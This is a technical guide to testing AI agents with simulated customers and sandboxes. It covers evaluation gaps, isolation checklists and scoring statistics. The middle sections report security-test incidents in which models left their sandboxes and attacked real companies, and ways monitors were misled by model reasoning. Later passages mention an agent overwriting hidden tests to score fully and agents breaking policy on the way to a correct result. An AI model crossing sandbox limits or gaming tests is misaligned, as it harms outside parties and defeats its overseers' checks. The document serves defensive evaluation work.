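
The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Each group had about 40 people in every age range, except that the researchers could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 and over.

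| Group | Agent's success | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated user's 50.0% is almost exactly right for SAE speakers but 10.6 points too high for AAVE speakers. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though the small number of older AAVE speakers makes this estimate uncertain. The differences between countries were not significant.

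It is unclear why the agent did worse with AAVE speakers. Both groups wrote messages of about the same length and were equally polite. The agent called the right tool with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% of conversations with the other group. Because race and dialect always went together in this sample, the study cannot show that dialect alone caused the difference.

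Giving the simulated user an identity did not reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it a typical name and a home city, the error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya.

They also ran all 115 retail tasks with four models as the customer. The same GPT-4o agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, which could explain part of the difference, but Jain and Sandhu found an even wider spread with newer models.

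### Too easy or too hard?

The two studies seem to disagree. In the Carnegie Mellon study, most simulated users made the tasks too easy, whereas Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are. On the three tasks where their agent never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users.

The results are compatible, because the Carnegie Mellon success rates are averages over all tasks, and there could be a similar reversal on the hardest ones. The simulated user in the second study was also slightly too easy on average.

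The reversal itself may be partly an artefact of how the researchers chose the tasks. If an agent has a true success rate of 20% on a task, the chance that it fails five times in a row is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Some tasks were therefore placed in the hardest group because of bad luck. The study then used those same five runs as the simulated success rate. Even a perfect simulated user would probably have scored above zero on new runs, as people did.

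Luck is a less convincing explanation for the tasks of moderate difficulty. On tasks where the agent succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with American users. Its average on all retail tasks was 67.8%, so new runs of these tasks should have tended to score above 60%. The evidence that simulated users are too easy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are too hard. However, each difficulty group contains only three tasks, so one unusual task can change a group's result considerably.

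A tester can avoid this problem by sorting tasks with one set of simulated runs and measuring success with another. Luck affects the difficulty groups in the Carnegie Mellon study less, because they are based on the average over all the simulated users.

### Looking human and giving the same results

Simulated users can pass for people without producing the same results. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, four annotators tried to pick the conversation with the real user from each pair. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is close to chance. The test shows only that the simulated users' messages looked natural.

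Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations to compare how closely simulated users resemble people with how closely they reproduce the agent's results with people. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as an ordinary simulated user, the agent's success rate differed by 21 points from its rate with people. PPol, a method that writes detailed personas, made the messages much more human-like according to a judge model, but the gap in success rate grew to 34 points.

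The paper's own method, CUE, cut the gap to 12 points with Gemini, but it did no better than the ordinary prompt with GPT-5.4 Mini and did worse with a small Llama model.

Builders often only need to know which of two agents is better, and a simulated user that is equally easy on both could still show this. Neither of the large human studies tested this, because each had people talk to just one agent.

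Zhou and colleagues tested whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, using 351 sessions in which real users had worked with agents on apps, designs and other products. They ranked nine agents by the reactions of simulated users and compared this with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The best of six simulated users had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67. If there were no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulated user whose overall behaviour was most lifelike had a correlation of only 0.44, which would mean 26 pairs.

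One reason is that simulated users can be too easily satisfied. In one of these sessions, the user wanted a logo and a banner. The simulated user wrote "perfect" to an agent that had made both images, and also to one that had supplied only prompts for making them elsewhere.

### Role-players, old models and flawed tasks

The people in the two τ-bench studies were also playing a part. They had no real purchase to return and no money at stake, so they may have been more patient or less careful than real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers are often unclear too, but some participants may have misread their instructions, which real customers don't have.

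Role-playing also sets the customer's goal in advance. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user cannot decide that it no longer wants its assigned goal. The human participants had assigned goals too, so these comparisons provide little evidence of how many real customers would give up or settle for something else.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers kept only the conversations that passed a screening by GPT-5. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had considered good. If it tended to reject confused or careless participants, the remaining ones would look more orderly than real customers.

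The agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, are no longer current, and a newer agent might cope better with terse or confused customers, so the success rates with human users are poor predictions for today's agents. The differences in behavior between simulated users and people may last longer. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) still reports a large gap in naturalness between real conversations and those of its newest trained model, UserLM-2.0. Simulated users also spoke much more often than people in another setting, a simulated kitchen in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), though their remarks were about the same length.

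Both studies used the original version of τ-bench, in which later audits found faulty tasks and scoring. Using the same tasks for people and simulated users reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a task wrongly accepts only one of two reasonable outcomes, the agent will score higher with a simulated user that always picks the expected outcome than with people, who sometimes pick the other.

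### Checking with a small group of people

A builder does not need to repeat every task with people. For Ruth's shop, a smaller check could work as follows:

1. Decide what the check has to establish, such as the success rate with customers or which of two agents is better. For a comparison of agents, people have to talk to both.
2. Remove tasks with more than one reasonable outcome, or accept every such outcome. Then draw tasks at random from each domain and level of difficulty.
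3. Recruit people who resemble the shop's customers, including any groups that the agent may serve badly. Ask them about their instructions beforehand, so that misreadings do not count as the agent's failures.
4. Use the same agent, tools and length limit for people and simulated users, and show both the same information.
5. Record the task reward, the customer's own judgement and the cause of each failure separately.
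6. If the results lead to changes in the simulated user, check the new version with different people and tasks.

The results can also correct the simulated success rate for the full set of tasks:

estimate = S_all + (P_sample − S_sample)

S_all is the success rate with the simulated user on all tasks. S_sample and P_sample are the rates with the simulated user and with people on the sampled tasks. Suppose the success rate with the simulated user is 75% on all tasks and 76% on a sample of 40, and the rate is 64% with people on the same sample. The corrected estimate is then 63%. If the sample has a larger share of hard tasks than the full set, the tester has to weight the results to account for this.

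The uncertainty depends on how much the gap between people and the simulated user varies from task to task. If its standard deviation is 40 points, the 95% margin for 40 tasks is about

1.96 × 40 / √40 ≈ 12 points

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 75%. That range is barely narrow enough to detect a gap like the largest one at Carnegie Mellon, and far too wide to separate two agents that differ by three points. Halving the margin of error would take about 160 tasks.

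The correction is useful only when simulated results predict human ones fairly well. Otherwise, the gap varies so much between tasks that the tester would do better to report only the people's success rate. Prediction-powered inference, a more refined method, accounts for how good the predictions are. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) presents it as a way to recruit fewer people while still including some.

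### What holds without a human sample

Some findings do not depend on how realistic the simulated customer is. If the log shows that the agent refunded Ruth twice after one request, it could make the same mistake with a real customer. However, the shop cannot learn from the simulation how often this will happen.

A large improvement from one version of an agent to the next is also good enough to guide development if it appears with several different simulated users. The improvement is then less likely to depend on how one model behaves, though all of the simulated users may share a tendency, such as giving information too early.

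A builder who has tested an agent only with simulated users should not claim a success rate for real customers, rank agents whose scores are close, report how satisfied customers will be, or claim that the agent serves different groups equally well. In the retail study, the simulated user gave a single success rate of 50%, which did not show that the agent would fail AAVE speakers much more often than SAE speakers.

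## Keeping test actions away from real systems

A simulation connected to outside systems can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, whereas an unrealistic customer only makes the results less useful. Suppose the builder of Ruth's shop simulates the order records but leaves `send_label` connected to the company's mail server. If Ruth's invented e-mail address belongs to a real person, that person gets a parcel label. If somebody has also copied the payment key from the live shop, `issue_refund` moves real money. Neither could happen if the environment had no outside network access, so restricting the network matters most.

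### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, four large AI developers reported that their models had broken into real systems during tests run by Irregular, a firm that checks new models for security risks. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise in which the agent helps a malicious employee get into a company's database. The engineers made up a company name but overlooked a little-known real domain that matched it, and the environment had unintended internet access. The instructions gave the correct internal addresses, and the agents stayed inside the environment in most runs, but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

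Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August, and Meta confirmed a case to Fortune (2026) the same week. Google confirmed three break-ins in September.

| Developer and model | What the model reached | How it regarded the target |
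|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside parties | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data; it also deleted records | As a real company that belonged to the exercise |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a harmful package it had published, and a security company's database | As a simulation, according to its written reasoning |
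| Anthropic, internal research model | One company's application | As part of a copy of the internet, until it concluded otherwise and stopped |
| OpenAI, model not named | One website and its data | As part of the simulation |
| Meta, model not confirmed | Another company's service | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini | Systems at three companies | As part of the test; it stopped in all three cases |

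Google's entry is based on a statement by its vice president of security engineering in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Gemini retrieved no information.

Meta has given the fewest details. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter questioning Meta's containment and monitoring. But according to the AI Incident Database, Meta had not publicly confirmed the name or a fuller account of what happened inside the affected company.

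Irregular traces the public cases to a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account, in which each of the three incidents came from a different scenario. The Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases and one of Google's happened because the mock company shared its name with a real one. Mythos 5 instead found a document telling the mock company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist, so it published one under that name on the public registry. In Google's other two cases, Gemini found working credentials in public repositories through web searches, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. A better check of the company name would have prevented some of these break-ins, but a closed network should have prevented all of them.

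Irregular said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that none of this was a sandbox escape. That is fair, because the way out of the test environment was already open. OpenAI's models did escape a sealed environment in a separate incident in July, using a previously unknown flaw to get out and reach Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

### Why nobody noticed for months

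Anthropic began looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had reached real organisations. A random sample of 1,000 of the runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either. Representative Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

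The full review missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dates from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

OpenAI and Google learned of their cases from Irregular in late July. Irregular says that the break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns into a run, and that its logs were full of attacks the agents were supposed to make. This makes the break-ins hard to spot by reading transcripts. But a sealed environment's network log should contain no successful outside connections, so even one would have been enough to raise the alarm.

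Irregular has disabled the affected exercise and plans to recheck invented names before each run, since people keep registering new domains. Anthropic paused its cyber tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and built a monitor that can block an action before it runs. OpenAI said it would review how it approves and supervises outside tests. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google told the three companies what had happened and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

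### What the models took the targets for

In July, Anthropic argued that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, so anything they could reach looked like part of the simulation. The company has since withdrawn the strong form of this claim because it relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

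The evidence against the explanation that models go outside a sandbox because they think the systems are simulated is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic took each tool result from an incident in which the model left its sandbox and showed it in isolation to other copies of the model. They judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly read the evidence that way only three times. Anthropic also reran the episode from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing its package, with stronger signs that the network was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these reruns, compared with 11% without the stronger signs, but it went outside the sandbox about as often.

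Blunter messages worked better. When a tool result stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns.

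The research model's decision to stop may also have been due to chance, because the model continued the attack in most reruns. A builder therefore cannot count on the agent to notice that it has left the simulation, or to stop if it notices.

### When the internet is on deliberately

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI ran 122 tests with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included sending malicious files to real people. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), states that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

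The agents were allowed online, so no barrier had failed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not cover how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. One agent also reused an access token that another had left in public, so material from one run affected a later one. Resetting the simulated world would not have removed the token.

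AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. AISI had far fewer runs to watch, but the difference still suggests that monitoring traffic is better than relying on transcripts.

### A checklist before the first run

After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers of its less restricted models to follow a set of rules, which it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The checklist below applies most of these rules to an environment like Ruth's shop and adds some precautions.

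1. Block all outgoing traffic, then allow only what the test needs. For most tests this is the connection to the language model, and its access key should stay outside the environment. The block must cover every tool, including the browser, the package installer and the mail server.
2. Use credentials that are worthless elsewhere and names that nobody can own. The payment key should work only in the provider's test mode. Internet standards reserve endings such as `.test` and `.invalid`, so `ruth.adler@mail.test` cannot belong to a real person. If such an address would make it too obvious that this is a test, the builder can register an ordinary domain and keep it. Package names need the same care, preferably with a private registry inside the environment.
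3. Confirm that the agent can finish the task inside the environment. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the agent looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. Fault injection can create the same situation, since a permanent fault may leave no legitimate way to finish, so the builder should have the agent report the problem and should accept that as a correct ending.
4. Test the barrier from the inside before the agent runs. A script should try to reach an outside address through every tool, by name and by number, and fail each time. It should also reach one permitted address, because a broken script would fail everywhere and make the barrier look perfect. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model itself look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
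5. Put the limits in the prompt as instructions. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second becomes false if the barrier fails.
6. Watch the traffic and the tool calls while the agent runs. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which persuaded it that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.
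7. Decide in advance what ends a run. For the shop, any successful connection to an address that is not on the list should end the episode and pause every other episode with the same set-up. The monitor should cut off the network as well as stop the agent, since a command can keep running after the software reports that it has aborted it. The builder should save the logs before resetting anything.
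8. Write down who must be told, and who tells them. The list should include the affected organisation, the model's developer, the testing firm and any public service the agent used. It should also name the person responsible for each barrier, because Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

An incident report should begin with any harm to outsiders. Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems, but its customers were the AI developers, so the statement did not cover outsiders. A professor quoted by The Record said the statement was probably true but could be misleading because of where it appeared in the report.

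The third item matters outside security testing too. Anthropic gave its models simulated programming, data and operations tasks that tempted them to cross the sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests. A shop agent has much less reason to attack anything, but it can still send an e-mail or a payment through a route that somebody forgot to close.

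### Read-only access to live services

Some information, such as a courier's current delivery times, is hard to simulate well, so a builder may let the agent read from a live service but not change anything there. The agent then gets current data, with the delays and clutter of the real system, and nobody has to maintain a copy.

*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests its recommendation software. Engineers replay recorded requests to a new version of one service, which passes some of its own calls on to live services. The requests only fetch recommendations, but they have still caused damage. In one case, they repeatedly triggered a hidden timeout bug in a shared service, and its workers (running copies of the program) kept crashing and restarting. In another, the new version sent badly formed data that left some workers unable to handle any requests until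 they were restarted.

Meta protects its live services from test traffic in three ways. Where it can, it sends the traffic to isolated copies of the service. For the ranking service that Nadgowda and colleagues measured, these copies used less than 1% of the normal capacity and had more than 200,000 abnormal worker exits in 90 days, none of which directly affected the workers serving users. Monitors also cancel a test when a live service shows sustained trouble, and about 5% of the ranking service's tests were cancelled this way. Meta can also restrict a test to a small group of live workers, which limits the damage from a single bad request that a monitor would detect too late.

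These figures come from replayed requests at one company, and an agent's calls are harder to predict. If 1,024 episodes run at once, as in the training runs of *Agent World Model*, and each makes one lookup every two seconds, the live service receives 512 extra requests per second, which might overload a small shop's order system.

A read can leak data in both directions. If the agent searches the web for a customer's name and address, the search company receives them. If it opens a real customer's order, the details enter the trajectory and may then reach the model's provider, the simulated user, the judge and the stored logs. A reply may also contain a secret, as when Gemini's searches returned working credentials. Some reads also change the system they read from, since opening a one-time link uses it up and opening an unread message marks it as read.

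The builder should enforce read-only access through the permissions of the tool's account, because a tool called `get_order` may still use a key that can issue refunds. A small program between the agent and the service can allow only listed lookups, remove personal details, reuse recent replies and limit the number of requests. Ruth's shop needs little of this because her order can come from a database of invented customers. Only the courier's delivery times require a live connection, and that lookup needs a postcode but not her name.

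## Scoring runs and deciding how many are enough

A finished episode leaves a final database and a trajectory. The τ-bench task reward checks the database and a few required details in the agent's messages, which is too little for a shop that wants to know whether an agent is safe to use. A builder should score four things:

- whether the final records are right
- whether the agent made any forbidden or unrequested change
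- what it told the customer
- whether it took a harmful step that it later reversed

### A correct ending with a leak on the way

Suppose Ruth gives only her name and says she wants to return something. The agent guesses her e-mail address instead of asking for it, and the address it guesses belongs to another customer, Rosa Adler. The agent opens Rosa's only order, starts a return, and tells Ruth a courier will collect the blood-pressure monitor from 14 Mill Lane. Ruth replies that this isn't her order and gives her e-mail address. The agent cancels Rosa's return and then handles the return of Ruth's lamp correctly.

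| What to check | Result |
|---|---|
| Order 5012 at the end | Correct: lamp in return, $25 due |
| All other records at the end | Same as at the start |
| Messages to the customer | Ruth has learned Rosa's address and what she bought |
| Log of calls that change records | A return on Rosa's order, cancelled four minutes later |

τ-bench's score would be 1, because the first two rows are all that a comparison of databases can see. Cancelling the return restores Rosa's record but not her privacy.

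A builder can keep such steps in the score by recording each error as an event with a beginning and, if the agent repairs it, an end. *When to Intervene?* (2026) labels agent errors this way and counts a repeat after a repair as a new event. Language models proposed the labels, and researchers checked every one by hand.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct final state that the agent reached by breaking the rules. A manual review of 32 cases flagged by the judge, all from GPT-5 on airline tasks, confirmed 30. Typical violations were offering compensation that the policy did not allow and misstating the cancellation rules. In the other two cases, the judge had blamed the agent for something the simulation did.

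However, counting every broken rule can exaggerate the problem. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet episodes with a perfect τ²-bench reward contained at least one violation. But 449 of the 723 violations in all of Claude's episodes were for writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which rarely hurts anyone. A builder should decide beforehand which violations fail an episode. For the shop, revealing another customer's data should fail it, but skipping the calculator tool probably shouldn't.

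### What an agent can score by doing nothing

A final-state check can also pass an agent that has done no work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks for task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that a passing score indicates success. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

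In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. A trivial agent that returned an empty reply and stopped passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o. Another trivial agent, which printed the whole database, passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because a few tasks only require certain text to appear anywhere in the reply.

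These figures are better read as the score an agent can get without any skill. Zhu and colleagues describe them as overestimates of performance, but a capable agent may refuse the same requests for the right reasons. Repeating the runs doesn't expose the problem, because an agent that does nothing will do nothing in every run.

Other benchmarks had different faults, which could raise or lower scores. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, lowering one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points.

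Several teams have since corrected τ-bench. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found that wrong answer keys and other inconsistencies limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. One answer key exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's own policy forbids. They also found too little detail in 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones. Their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, changed the scores considerably (percentages, averaged over three runs):

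| Model | Airline, original → corrected | Retail, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 → 78.9 | 77.1 → 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 → 72.1 | 73.3 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 → 58.5 | 64.3 → 66.9 |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks, so the errors had affected the ranking as well as the scores.

Sierra's τ³-bench includes fixes from Amazon's audit of τ²-bench and from other contributors, more than 75 in total according to EvalScope's documentation. Sierra's announcement does not mention the do-nothing agent. Some of the corrected answers in τ-Bench Verified still consist only of lookups, so an agent that does nothing would pass those tasks too if the score compared only databases. A builder should run a do-nothing agent on any benchmark, even a current one, before trusting it. In the shop, a task that calls for a refusal should also require the agent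 to look up the order and tell the customer the correct reason.

### Rules and judges

Comparing databases takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it depends on the answer key and misses careless lookups. For example, the agent's lookup of Rosa's order did real harm but would not have lowered its score. Cuadron and colleagues found that each extra or missing state-changing call, relative to the reference solution, cut the odds of success by 55 to 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by at most 19%. This difference is partly due to the scoring, because a lookup cannot change the final database.

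Rules that check the trajectory can catch that lookup. Ordinary code can check that the agent opened no order before the customer gave an e-mail address, and that every order the agent changed belonged to that customer. Such rules miss anything their author did not foresee, and they cannot reliably interpret language, such as whether "go on then" means yes.

A language-model judge can assess the meaning of messages, but it makes mistakes that code would not. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, is to find the total time to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but Zhu and colleagues report that the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8 minutes, which is 53. A builder should therefore use code to check amounts, dates and record numbers, and use the judge for the meaning of messages.

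People should then label a sample of the judge's passes and a separate sample of its failures. If p is the judge's pass rate, a the share of passes that are wrong and b the share of failures that are wrong, the corrected success rate is

p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

With p = 75%, a = 8% and b = 4%, this gives 70%. Zhu and colleagues make a similar correction for BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, after an audit of 500 tasks found errors in 11.65% of the answer keys. They assume that passes and failures are wrong equally often. The top entry's score of 74.9% becomes a range of 66.8 to 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th.

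### Succeeding every time

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If a tester runs a task n times and sees c successes, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. With 8 runs, 6 successes and k = 4, it is

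C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15 / 70 ≈ 21%

The tester calculates this for each task and averages the results. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. In this example it is 100%, because any four runs must include a success. Pass@k suits a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, but not a task like issuing a refund, where the customer gets only one run.

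The shortcut (c/n)^k, which gives 32% here, tends to overstate pass^k when there are few runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times, uses a plug-in estimate of this kind and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2. The model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

Even with this generous estimate, newer models are far from consistent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20 at 47.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 46.9%, although Astra ranked only fifth on average success. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of 17.6%.

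### More tasks or more repeats?

Repeats are necessary for pass^k, but they improve the estimate of the average success rate less than new tasks do. Suppose an agent succeeds 75% of the time on average, and its true rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. Running 100 tasks once gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Running each of them eight times reduces the margin only to 6, while running 800 different tasks once reduces it to 3.

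Repeated runs of one task also resemble one another, so a tester should not treat them as independent when calculating the margin. The tester can instead resample whole tasks, keeping all runs of a task together. With this method, GPT-5.2's average of 46.3% on the 507 tasks has a margin of about 3 points. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would give a margin of only 1 point.

Testers should compare two versions of an agent on the same tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose result changed. If the new version consistently solves 12 tasks that the old one did not, but fails 4 that the old one solved, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so the tester needs more tasks before announcing an improvement.

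Estimates of consistency can also be unstable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Sonnet's results varied between repeats on 25% of tasks in one set of runs and 46% in another with the same configuration. The second set used 50 of the 87 tasks from the first.

### When nothing goes wrong

If an agent causes a particular harm with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so after 300 runs without harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n runs without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is approximately 3/n.

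The bound applies only to the simulated mix of tasks, customers and faults. It still allows a rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 100 harmful episodes in every 10,000 returns. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a harmful episode. Irregular's break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so 300 of those runs would have had at least a 97% chance of containing none.

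Two mistakes make the bound too low. The first is counting repeated runs of the same task as independent. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times, and the harm arises only in certain kinds of task, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, with a bound near 10%. The second is ignoring harms that the checks miss. If the checks detect only half of the privacy breaches, 300 runs without an alarm give a bound of about 2%, not 1%.

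### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a success rate leaves out too much about how an agent behaves. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divide them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, types of action, order of actions and use of resources |
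| Robustness (3) | Success with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, divided by normal success |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures, plus a score that combines both |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how severe the violations are |

For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, because the measure is designed to exclude ability. Three successes in five score only 0.04. With so few runs, the score is a little too high on average. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2, although its true consistency is 0.

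The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because of problems such as wrong answer keys and dates already in the past, which Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions.

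Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer constraints. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

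Most models handled the injected faults well but were more sensitive to a reworded request. The first result should not reassure builders too much, because agents did badly with MCP-Injector's faults, which were mostly permanent. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent design per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. With only 26 tasks, small differences between models don't mean much.

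### Where the variation comes from

Five runs of a τ-bench task are also five conversations with a simulated user, so an inconsistent result may not be the agent's doing. To separate the causes, a builder can hold everything else fixed and vary one part at a time:

- For the agent, restore the same snapshot and conversation just before an important decision, and let the agent choose its next action 20 times.
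- For the simulated user, replay the same conversation up to one of the agent's questions and generate 20 answers.
- For the tools, repeat an identical series of calls from the same starting state. Coded tools with a fixed clock and seed should give identical results.
- For the judge, score the same trajectory several times.

The last check is whether scores differ more between separate runs than between two scorings of the same record. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), they did on most measures. On one measure, though, the judge's two scores for the same record differed by 0.13 on average, while the scores of separate runs differed by only 0.11. We can learn little about the agent from a difference between two runs on that measure.

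These checks do not show how the parts affect each other over a whole episode. To test that, a builder can write four versions of Ruth that differ in how much information they volunteer, and run the agent five times with each. If the agent always succeeds with three versions and always fails with the fourth, the kind of customer explains the failures. If it succeeds three or four times with every version, the failures come from variation within each conversation, and the separate checks can help locate the cause.

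### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to tell a real difference from a change in the test. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made AI tests, lists its τ²-bench results for GPT-5 beside those of the official leaderboard. On airline tasks, it reports 58.0%, with a standard error of 7.1 points, and the leaderboard reports 62.5%, so the gap is smaller than the standard error. Inspect Evals also names the user model and gives the number of attempts and the message limits.

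A report on Ruth's shop might contain the following, with invented figures:

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, reasoning setting, instructions, tools and turn limit |
| Simulated user | Model version, blueprints, and how often it broke its instructions |
| Tools | How each one works, the clock rule, the fault schedule and any live connections |
| Tasks | Version 1.2, 120 tasks; six others removed before testing, with reasons |
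| Runs | Eight per task, 960 in all; every run that ended in an environment error, with its cause |
| Success | Average 81% (75–87%); pass^8 52% (43–61%); intervals from resampling tasks |
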